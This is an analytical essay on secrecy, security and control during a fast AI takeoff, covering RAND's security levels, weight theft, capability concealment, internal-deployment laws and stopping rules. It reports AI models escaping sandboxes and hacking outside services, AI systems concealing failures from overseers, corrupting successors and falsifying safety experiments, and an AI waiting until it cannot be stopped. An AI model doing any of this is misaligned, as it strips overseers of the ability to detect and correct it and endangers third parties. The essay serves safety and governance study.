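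Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he reported that the main closed research programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, and he didn't blame secrecy. But he and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, so any speed-up from the policy was not enough.

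MIRI's experience is weak evidence about closure in general. Very ambitious research usually fails, and no comparable institute pursued the same ideas in public. MIRI was also small, and a handful of theorists who stop publishing lose most of the people able to find their mistakes. A company with thousands of researchers can get much of its criticism from colleagues.

### How long a secret lasts

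Yudkowsky complained that whenever researchers consider keeping an idea to themselves, somebody points out that another group will probably publish something similar six months later. This is often true, but a project's lead is also about six months, so a project that publishes at once gives up that time.

Ideas also vary a lot in how long they stay secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, calls this an idea's shelf life. Some innovations give their owner an advantage for weeks and others for years. If software efficiency triples every year, a rival that obtained a year's worth of unpublished ideas would benefit as much as from tripling its chips.

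In a fast takeoff, how long an idea stays exclusive to the leader depends on how much the rival's research has sped up. Suppose a rival would need six months to find the idea at the ordinary pace of research. A leader already working five times faster makes as much progress in those six months as it would in 30 months at the ordinary pace. But once the rival has also sped up fivefold, it needs only about five weeks to find a similar idea. Closure is therefore most valuable while the leader has accelerated and the others haven't.

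Another objection is that much of a secret's value lies in knowing that something is possible. A rival that has seen a method work can put its best people on it without wondering whether it is worth trying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders could easily notice the basic idea and reverse-engineer it, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A company can reveal that a method exists by releasing a product, even if it never publishes how the method works.

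Even after that, there is probably quite a lot left to protect. In Epoch AI's invention test, even models that had probably read about the human method couldn't fully match it. A working method includes many small choices that a description leaves out. Rivals with skilled human researchers would no doubt do better than those models, but they too would have to spend time and chips working out the details.

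### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to military takeover. One requires only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. The researchers defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

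- **Level 1** stops amateurs and attackers who try the same trick on everybody. It consists of ordinary good practice, such as two-step logins and regular software updates.
- **Level 2** stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or don't have a particular target. The weights stay on guarded servers, and outside specialists test the defences.
- **Level 3** stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Very few people have access to the weights, and they have to use software that makes copying difficult.
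- **Level 4** stops most standard operations by leading state hackers, the kind that the most capable countries can carry out more than a hundred times a year. The project isolates the machines that store the weights, bans other devices near them and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.
- **Level 5** stops top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The limit on outgoing data protects the weights because the files are so large. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only outside connection carries one megabyte per second, a thief would have to use the whole connection for 23 days, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice. The limit does not protect the training method, because a ten-kilobyte note explaining it would pass through in a hundredth of a second, and an engineer could remember the method without sending anything.

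For this reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up five separate levels for protecting ideas. These depend mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing up people, documents and computers so that very few staff know the whole method. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen idea is useful only to a thief with the chips and engineers to apply it, but can then be used in every later model.

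Yudkowsky's standard of adequate security is that a major government couldn't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort. This is close to RAND's level 4, which would probably be too low during a fast takeoff. A government that believed a foreign company was weeks away from superintelligence would make an unusual effort, so the project would need level 5.

### How secure the developers are

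The developers seem to be well short of that. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading developers might already take the measures that the two lowest levels require for protecting ideas, and could probably begin on the third. They expected the top two levels to require changes in how a company works, and possibly government help. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out the first version of a standard for level 5 in May 2026. Before then, a company that wanted to build a data centre to that level had little guidance to follow.

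Earlier accounts from people close to the companies are more alarming. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), based on a year-long investigation with more than a hundred interviews, concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Insiders had also told Harris and Harris before 2024 that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security staff at these companies take it for granted that China has got in and could take what it wanted.

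These claims are hard to check. The sources are mostly anonymous, Harris and Harris were making the case for a government project, and Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him. RAND also tells any company at level 3 to assume that attackers have access it doesn't know about, so a security chief who says "we're probably penetrated" may be following that advice.

Harris and Harris mention a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers who obtained a key to encrypted data on Microsoft's cloud. Neither theft is known to have included a leading model's weights. But RAND's experts said that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states had never become public, so the lack of a proven case offers little reassurance. Harris and Harris also found that most American developers had improved their security since 2024, though not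 enough to stop Chinese operations.

### What better security costs

Better security slows research. At the lower security levels the burden is small, but at the top two, researchers may have to work in shielded rooms, pass government-style background checks and accept limits on travel and on whom they talk to. An engineer who can't see another team's results may repeat a failed experiment, and someone who would have spotted a safety problem may never see the part of the system that contains it.

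A made-up example shows when stricter security is worth slowing research. A project has a six-month lead and faces a 50% chance that a rival will steal everything within a year, so its expected lead at the end of the year is three months. Stricter security would halve the chance of theft but slow research by 10%, which would shorten the lead by 1.2 months over the year. The expected lead would then be 75% of 4.8 months, or 3.6 months. If the same measures slowed research by 30%, the lead would shrink by 3.6 months and the expected lead would fall to 1.8. In that case the project would do better to keep its weaker security, unless the thief might use the system recklessly, because the project would have more to lose from that than from losing its lead.

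Companies may also weigh security against speed differently from the public. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he guessed the company's leaders didn't care. He thought they wouldn't lose their jobs over poor security but would lose their chance at glory if they fell behind. Kokotajlo likewise believes that companies avoid measures that might work because they would take too much time. If this is right, no company will move to the higher security levels unless its rivals do too or a government forces it to.

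Security also takes a long time to build. Harris and Harris estimate that many of the measures for a secure national project would take months to years, and note that a company can't redesign chips overnight or quickly replace Chinese components in its data centres. In a takeoff that lasts a few months, a project will have roughly the security it started with. Among the few things it can do in a day are restrict access and stop publishing.

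At the highest levels of security, a project may also depend on a state. Governments run background checks, know which foreign agencies are attacking and can post armed guards. But a state that guards the project can also take control of it. Yudkowsky thought that attempts to get military-grade security would probably backfire, because he doubted that anyone could find an organisation able to provide it whose commanders could be trusted. He wanted technical leaders to be able to erase the disks if the project's board suddenly tried to release the AI to everyone, which soldiers guarding the servers would be unlikely to allow.

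RAND's security levels don't address this danger because they are mostly designed to stop foreign states from stealing weights in secret. RAND does warn that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use their powers against domestic organisations.

### Does security encourage racing?

Better security might also make the race worse by increasing the rewards of winning. The forum post *Hot Take* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model as soon as a developer had trained it, nobody could profit from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and states would have a huge incentive to race. Each improvement in security moves the world a little towards the second extreme.

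According to the post, a problem with this argument is that if weak security discourages investment, investors should already have been staying away, but OpenAI had just raised $40 billion.

An AI company earns money from its customers for as long as its service is better or more convenient than the alternatives. A foreign spy agency that steals the company's model is unlikely to open a rival service under its own name, and any thief would need chips to run the model. Theft therefore threatens only part of an investor's return, and preventing it would add only a little to an already enormous incentive to invest.

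The objection is stronger for governments. A state that wants a military advantage cares much more than a software company does about being the only one with the system. If it expects its enemies to steal whatever it builds, it may decide that a crash programme isn't worth the money, and good security could lead it to start one after all.

But good security also lets the leading project pause. A project that expects its rivals to steal its system next month gains nothing by delaying its work for safety, because the rivals will carry on with the stolen copy. If it can prevent the theft, it can use some of its lead to pause. Security makes the race less dangerous only if the leader does pause, and leaders who joined the race to dominate everyone else are the least likely to.

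## Secrecy about what the system can do

A project that has stopped publishing and locked up its weights still has to decide whom to tell how capable its best system is. Each of the system's capabilities can be in one of four states:

| State | Who knows about the capability | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Everyone | Anyone with an account |
| Announced but unreleased | Everyone | Staff, and people the project invites |
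| Disclosed to officials or reviewers | Staff and a few outsiders, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Staff, and sometimes those outsiders |
| Concealed | Some of the staff | Some of the staff |

A company can keep different capabilities of the same model secret to different degrees. It might sell the model for writing code, tell only government officials how well the model could help someone make a virus, and tell nobody how much the model speeds up the company's own research.

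A project can guard its weights tightly and still tell the world what the model can do. A page of test scores takes up a few kilobytes and contains none of the weights. Outsiders can also use the model without getting its weights, because they send questions to the project's servers and receive only text. If ten thousand researchers each drew 100,000 words a day from the model, they would receive a billion words, or about six gigabytes. That is about 7% of the 86 gigabytes a day that the one-megabyte-per-second connection can carry, and the same connection would need 23 days to carry two terabytes of weights. But every outside connection gives attackers something to probe, so a project at RAND's highest security level might prefer to invite a smaller number of researchers into the building.

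### The case for concealment

A company that has just automated much of its own research has several reasons to keep quiet about it. Rivals would learn from an announcement that this is possible, and could use the news to raise money. In some game-theory models, developers take more risks when they know one another's progress. Ordinary people might panic, since a system that can do a researcher's job can probably do theirs, and a frightened government might shut the project down. A foreign government might conclude that it had only a few months before it was permanently outmatched, and sabotage or bomb the data centres.

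The fear of attack is the most serious of these reasons. But concealment would have to fool foreign intelligence services, which are better at finding things out than almost anyone else. Secrecy might still help a little, because a public announcement would put a foreign government under pressure to respond, while it could quietly choose not to act on a spy's report.

Hiding what the system can do postpones panic and may make it worse. If research runs five times faster than before and the project says nothing for six months, the public eventually learns in one day of progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace.

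### Kokotajlo's case against it

Kokotajlo argued the opposite in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He starts from the premise that secrecy will happen by default. He guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists internally.

A later measurement roughly agrees with the lower half of that range. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart from METR's October study to compare the models that Anthropic's staff could use with the ones the public could use. Between late February and late September 2026, the staff's models were ahead by about five points on average on Anthropic's capabilities index. Claude had gained 16 points on Epoch's index in a little over a year, so if the two scales are comparable, five points is four or five months of progress. (Brinton's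 figure is about release, and a company can announce a model before releasing it.)

Kokotajlo expects leaders to extend the gap once they have AGI, because they will fear public backlash, competitors and being shut down, and because they will need fewer people than earlier secret projects did. His examples of those earlier projects are Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, both of which leaked.

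Because of this secrecy, very few people will check the system. Kokotajlo estimates a few dozen, and thinks their task will be unusually hard. Some alignment failures are easy to find because the system does nothing to hide them, but in others the system tries to stop people from noticing and correcting the failure. A single failure that the system conceals could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers. Kokotajlo expects hurried, mostly automated development to produce at least a few of these.

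An equally small group of company leaders and officials in the executive branch of the US government will make the decisions. They will have to decide whether the system should ever lie for the greater good, and whose side it should take if the company and the government come into conflict. Somebody may propose retraining the system so that people can read its thoughts, which would take a lot of time and money and make it perform much worse. The same group would have to decide whether to do this, and its members would have the most to lose from a delay.

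Outsiders don't know about the mistakes made by the people who know what the system can do, so they can't correct them. Kokotajlo thinks even a company with bad intentions would tell the White House. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one whom the company has already asked for help in keeping the technology from China will see the whistleblower as a traitor. He can't evaluate the safety evidence himself, though, and every expert he brings in is another person who could leak the secret.

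The secrecy also fails to keep information from the people it is aimed at. Kokotajlo compares it with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid the work from Congress, partly because they feared it would cut their funding. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did.

He concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system run by a small group who believe it is aligned. If they are right, they will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

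The Manhattan Project also offers some evidence against Kokotajlo's view. Before the first test, some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations in secret, concluded that it wouldn't, and were right. A small closed group can get a very important question right if it has good theory. Kokotajlo answers that AI developers don't have such a theory. He points out that SpaceX's Starship rockets kept blowing up even though the company had well-understood physics and decades of measurements. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a large neural network will end up with, and researchers can't yet reliably measure those goals afterwards.

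Recent evidence also suggests that insiders overlook things through ordinary lapses, even in systems nobody is trying to hide. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the company failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests.

Letting more people check the system could make a hidden flaw more likely to be found. Suppose each person's chance of noticing the flaw is independent of everyone else's. Thirty insiders with a 1% chance each would have a 26% chance of finding it between them, while ten thousand outsiders, each a hundred times less likely to notice it, would have a 63% chance. The real advantage would be smaller, because people who run the same tests miss the same flaws. Finding the flaw also isn't enough, since Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions.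 But its members would have to make them in front of people who understood the problem.

### What he would disclose

Kokotajlo used to share Bostrom's worry that openness would intensify the race and reward carelessness. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as fast as they could, whatever anybody announced. He had also thought of openness as a single scale, with total secrecy at one end and publishing the weights at the other. He had hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse the power.

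His proposals keep the weights secret and disclose most other things that bear on safety:

- Chief executives promise publicly not to train AGI in secret.
- Once a company's systems reach an agreed score on certain benchmarks, it publishes the best results of its internal systems on every capability that matters.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model the company is still using internally.
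- The company publishes a safety case, a written argument with evidence that it isn't endangering the public, and keeps it up to date. Employees may criticise it online without asking permission.

He is less sure of these proposals than of the argument behind them, and he admits that they would let some bad actors learn some things sooner.

The best reply is that the rivals he should consider are other American companies. China's intelligence services may well know what one company has built, but the others probably don't, because they can't hack and bribe their way in as a state can. Published scores would show them which kinds of research were working and help them persuade investors. Access to the model would help them even more, since they could train their own models on its answers. Disclosure would mainly hurt the company that made it, which might well be the most careful one.

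If a project has a six-month lead, a disclosure that saves its nearest rival one month of research shortens the pause the project could take by a month. An outside check on whether the pause is needed seems worth losing one month, but probably not four. Disclosing scores and safety arguments is likely to save the rival little time, because they contain few details of method and people in the industry often know roughly how their competitors are doing. Giving ten thousand people access is riskier, though a company can limit how much text each of them takes away.

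A rule that binds every company would remove the penalty for going first. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, describes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to make the model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it this way. Brinton likewise wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own research.

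Such a rule would end most concealment, but some models may be too dangerous to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that worry among staff in November. Brinton's title continues with the claim that such a model isn't safe for AI research either. This is sometimes true, since a model that deceives its overseers is dangerous both inside and outside the company, and arguably more so inside. But a model whose main danger is that it would help a terrorist make a virus could be fairly safe with a few hundred trusted researchers and very unsafe with a hundred million customers. Disclosing that kind of model to reviewers makes more sense than releasing it.

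### What the law requires

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found that nobody appeared to be governing the internal deployment of the most advanced systems. Apollo expected companies to keep more of their best systems in-house, and never release some of them, because using them to automate AI research would be worth more than selling access.

A review of more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union found that, in most of them, a court or regulator could read "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release. A few definitions explicitly included internal use. Existing law might therefore already cover in-house systems, but only if it is read broadly.

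Apollo also looked at how governments treat dangerous germs, new chemicals and new pesticides. In those fields, developers must assess the risks, tell the authorities about them and limit who may handle the material, even inside the organisation. The report's five recommendations to AI companies follow a similar pattern:

1. Test a system for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend, before staff start using it.
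2. Set rules for who may use it and for what.
3. Create a board to oversee decisions about internal use, and a team to monitor it.
4. Give selected staff and government agencies a description of the system's capabilities, test results and safeguards before internal use begins.
5. Draw up emergency plans with governments.

Apollo would tell only selected agencies what the system can do, while Kokotajlo would tell everybody. Apollo's approach gives rivals much less information, but it depends on those agencies having enough experts to understand what they receive and being willing to act.

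Lawmakers have since chosen something closer to Apollo's approach. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the framework must cover risks from internal use. California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires these developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

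An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to disclose these assessments publicly. A list of late changes prepared for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers dropped this requirement, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments added the duty to submit quarterly summaries on internal use, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Their text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also requires a developer to explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively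 internally", and how it handles the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

New York's RAISE Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which rules out the broader reading Apollo had hoped for. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it keeps in-house. The public can read the developer's general framework, but any information about that particular model goes to a state office in a confidential summary.

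Three months is also a long time in a takeoff, because a project working five times faster than before makes 15 months of progress at its old pace between summaries. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, including when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But a very large gain in capability doesn't count as an incident if the system hasn't misbehaved.

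Two other details weaken the New York law. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, but the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. The law also covers only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. If software efficiency triples every year, a model as capable as one that needs that many operations today will need only a ninth as many in two years, and the law won't cover it.

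Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Act, companies make disclosures comparable to California's transparency reports directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). But the Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the European market, and Kwon and Casper found that the Act covers internal use only in part. Regulators will therefore learn much more about a model that a company is preparing to sell than about one it plans to use only internally.

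The US government's own scheme also covers release. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of powerful models before launch but gave officials no power to block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the White House had kept the review rules secret from all but selected companies, and that more than 25 organisations had asked it to publish them. Senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could remove the state duties on internal use.

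### What an outside reviewer can find

The value of confidential disclosure depends on what a reader can do with it. In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Most of its tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

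METR saw the questions from Anthropic's survey of 16 employees and summaries of what happened afterwards, neither of which was public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees would have chosen it even if each had thought the chance was 40%. The survey's introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the capability in or out, which may have nudged them towards the reassuring answer.

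Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify, then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct its report.

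METR also found a gap in the argument. A model that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments, while people chose the direction, could speed up AI progress enormously without fully replacing a researcher. Finding this gap didn't require confidential evidence, but it helps to have a reader whose job is to look for such problems.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and customers had been using it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. A concealed model has no customers and may not have been tested by outsiders, so a reviewer would have to rely on the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

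The review was also slow by the standards of a takeoff. METR began on 6 March and gave Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. According to the dates on the chart Brinton used, most of Anthropic's staff had had access to an early version of the stronger Mythos model since late February. METR was therefore reviewing a model already out of date inside the company, and it stated that its conclusions didn't apply to Mythos.

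Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it redacted nothing, but a company that expected a damning review might do either. METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read their written reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no control over what it wrote.

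Reviews of this kind still depend on someone requesting them. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, kept the risk from automated research at "low", though with less confidence than before. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so, and that the report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it came out.

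### Can a takeoff be hidden?

All this assumes that a project could conceal a takeoff. A takeoff would need enormous data centres, which are visible in satellite photographs, but companies are building those anyway, and most of the construction would be finished before the takeoff began. From above, a building full of chips that do AI research looks the same as one full of chips that answer customers' questions, and it uses about as much electricity.

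Customers might notice if a project moved most of its chips to research, because the service would get slower or more expensive. An analyst might also work out that a company had far more chips than its customers needed. Both signs are ambiguous, since companies run short of chips for many reasons and outsiders don't know how much computing each answer takes. A project that needed new investors during the takeoff would have to show them something, but one that already had its chips could go several months without new investment. Kokotajlo allows for one technical obstacle, which is that the project can't keep the system in-house if it has to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

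A company can hide its machines more easily than it can prevent its employees from leaking. If a thousand employees know the secret and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in any month, it will almost certainly be out within six months. With 50 employees, the chance falls to 26%. Automating research would allow the company to tell fewer people, because AI workers don't go home or meet journalists, and the company can read everything they write and delete their memories. It would still have to move hundreds of researchers to other work without making them suspicious.

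A leak also has to be believed. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for the story about unreleased models, so people already knew that such models existed. But they have heard exaggerated claims about AI for years, and an employee who announced that the takeoff had begun would need proof, such as test results or records of the system at work. Security that stops a spy from copying files will usually stop a whistleblower from taking that proof.

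A project could therefore probably hide a takeoff from the public and most legislators for a few months, which may be as long as the takeoff lasts. The project would be much less likely to hide it from a foreign intelligence service that was already reading its email.

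## Keeping the system under control during development

A project that hides a takeoff for a few months still has to control the system during those months. Its staff have to notice problems, find their causes and fix them. In a fast takeoff, the system may change more in that time than today's models do in a year.

Suppose researchers discover that their system hides its mistakes, and they need a month to fix this. Claude has recently gained about one point a month on Epoch's capabilities index, so at that pace the corrected system would be only slightly more capable than the one that failed. If research ran ten times faster, the researchers would be applying a month-old fix to a system they hardly knew, because it would have gained about ten points in the meantime. That is well over half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

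Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought the acceleration would come at the worst possible time. He said in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic that systems at and beyond the level of human researchers would probably gain dangerous abilities nobody had predicted, just as people began to lose track of what the systems were doing. A careful company would want to slow down at that point, when its AI could speed it up the most. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the term "adaptation lag" for the way safety measures and laws fall behind fast-changing capabilities.

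Safety tests also go out of date sooner. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early version of OpenAI's safety rules required new tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a project's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and its software efficiency triples, effective compute doubles about every three and a half months. With software progress ten times faster, it doubles every three weeks. METR took seven weeks to review one part of Anthropic's risk report. At the faster pace, the rule would require two more rounds of tests in that time.

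Much of the danger comes before any customer uses the system. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. The models got around the controls that should have isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

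A misaligned system could do harm without escaping its developer's computers. Davidson worried that it might help train its successor and deliberately pass on its flaws. Clymer and colleagues add that it could falsify safety experiments or use chips for unapproved research. A safety check just before release would come too late to prevent any of this.

### Is there only one chance?

Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that people have to align the first truly dangerous system correctly on the first try. The argument has roughly four premises:

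1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned system could overpower everyone who tried to correct it.
2. People can survive a failure below that level and learn from it, but they can't survive one above it.
3. Nobody can test an alignment method above that level without running the very risk the method should prevent.
4. A method that works below that level may fail above it. For example, a weaker system might behave well only because people could still shut it down.

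If all four are true, the method has to work the first time anyone relies on it. Engineers rarely get anything so difficult right the first time, and the project would not get another try after a failure, unlike SpaceX, which could build another Starship after each explosion.

A common objection is that this assumes a very fast takeoff, in which a system might go from harmless to overwhelming in a week and leave researchers nothing in between to study. If capabilities instead rise over several years, researchers get a long series of systems, each a little more capable than the last. Some will misbehave while still too weak to do irreparable damage, and researchers can learn from each case. They can also use older systems they have come to trust to monitor newer ones.

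In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first try that really matters. But he thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that researchers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

Christiano is right to separate the two claims. The first three premises hold however slowly capabilities rise, because some system still has to be the first that could win. Speed mainly affects the fourth premise. Researchers' experience with the last system they studied safely is fairly good evidence about the first dangerous one if that system is one point stronger, but much weaker evidence if it is ten points stronger.

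The July incident partly supports the objection. Models too weak to do irreparable harm misbehaved, people noticed, and OpenAI changed its methods. But a more capable system might know to wait until nobody could stop it, and would then give no such warning.

Every later system has to be safe too, not just the first dangerous one, so talk of a single chance is in one respect too optimistic. If a project builds ten generations of dangerous systems and each has a 5% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one such failure is about 40%. A slower takeoff doesn't remove this problem, but it gives people time to reduce the risk from each system.

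### Rules for stopping

Warnings only help if the project acts on them, and tired people competing with a rival will easily find reasons not to. So it makes sense to agree beforehand on a stopping rule that specifies which measurement triggers a halt, who can order one, and what the project must show before it resumes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. The policies METR studied for the report's first version all used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

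To address the danger that AI speeds up AI research, Davidson proposed two conditions under which a company should stop development unless it already had a list of protective measures in place. The first is that it makes three years' worth of software progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2023, in less than 18 months. The second is that its AI can carry out a wide range of difficult research tasks by itself, because progress could jump too suddenly for the first condition to catch it. If the signs were ambiguous, the company would give the new model to a small fraction of its staff and measure how much faster they worked.

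*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese and Western institutions. It defines two thresholds for AI companies. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when AI agents could improve enough, within about a year and with little human help or computing power, to be able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Clymer and colleagues think companies may never reach the second.

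| | Davidson, 2023 | Clymer and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | Stop, unless the protective measures are ready | No automatic consequence |
| Outsiders | A respected third party must approve very high-stakes decisions | The developer quickly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks |
| Security | Withstands attacks by states | Withstands very well-equipped attackers, insiders and the AI itself |
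| Control inside the company | Alignment, isolation and monitoring keep the AI from corrupting its successors | Staff understand how they train and test the AI, and can detect serious misuse of chips |
| Use of AI labour | A commitment to put reducing risk first | No commitment |
| Speed | Regular measurement and a published speed limit | No limit |

Davidson's proposals are much more demanding than those of Clymer and colleagues, who describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action" and use them as deadlines for preparation. They warn that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A company could follow all of their recommendations without ever stopping development, though perhaps a group from rival countries and companies could not have agreed on more.

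By late 2026 at least one company was close to the first threshold in both schemes. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, taking it away reduces output as much as losing half the staff. The spring estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.6 to four times. Davidson's first trigger also amounts to a doubling, which falls within METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic (1.5 to 2.8), although METR measured test scores rather than software progress and compared them with a later period than Davidson's. A company could cite the lower end of METR's interval to justify carrying on, or the upper end to justify stopping. A safer rule would make the company stop unless it can show that it is below the threshold.

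Who makes the decision also matters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* suggested that four groups should each have to approve a risky step, and each have a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency. It gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the fatal launch but couldn't veto it. More vetoes mean more unnecessary pauses, but that is a reasonable tradeoff if wrongly continuing would be far worse than wrongly stopping.

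Showing that it is safe to resume may be the hardest part. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which models got out of the test environment, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). If each incident was a single run, models escaped in one run out of 47,000. At that rate, even if the company tried a fix that did nothing, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no escapes in another 141,000 runs.

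Engineers can also check directly that they have closed a particular hole, which is often better evidence than counting. But such checks cover only the holes they know about, and a more capable system may find others.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had to make these decisions after the July incident. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume.

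In early August, an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra did so well in tests that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if nobody plans to release it, so the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model was at that level. The company had acted more than three weeks before it was sure, as a cautious stopping rule would require.

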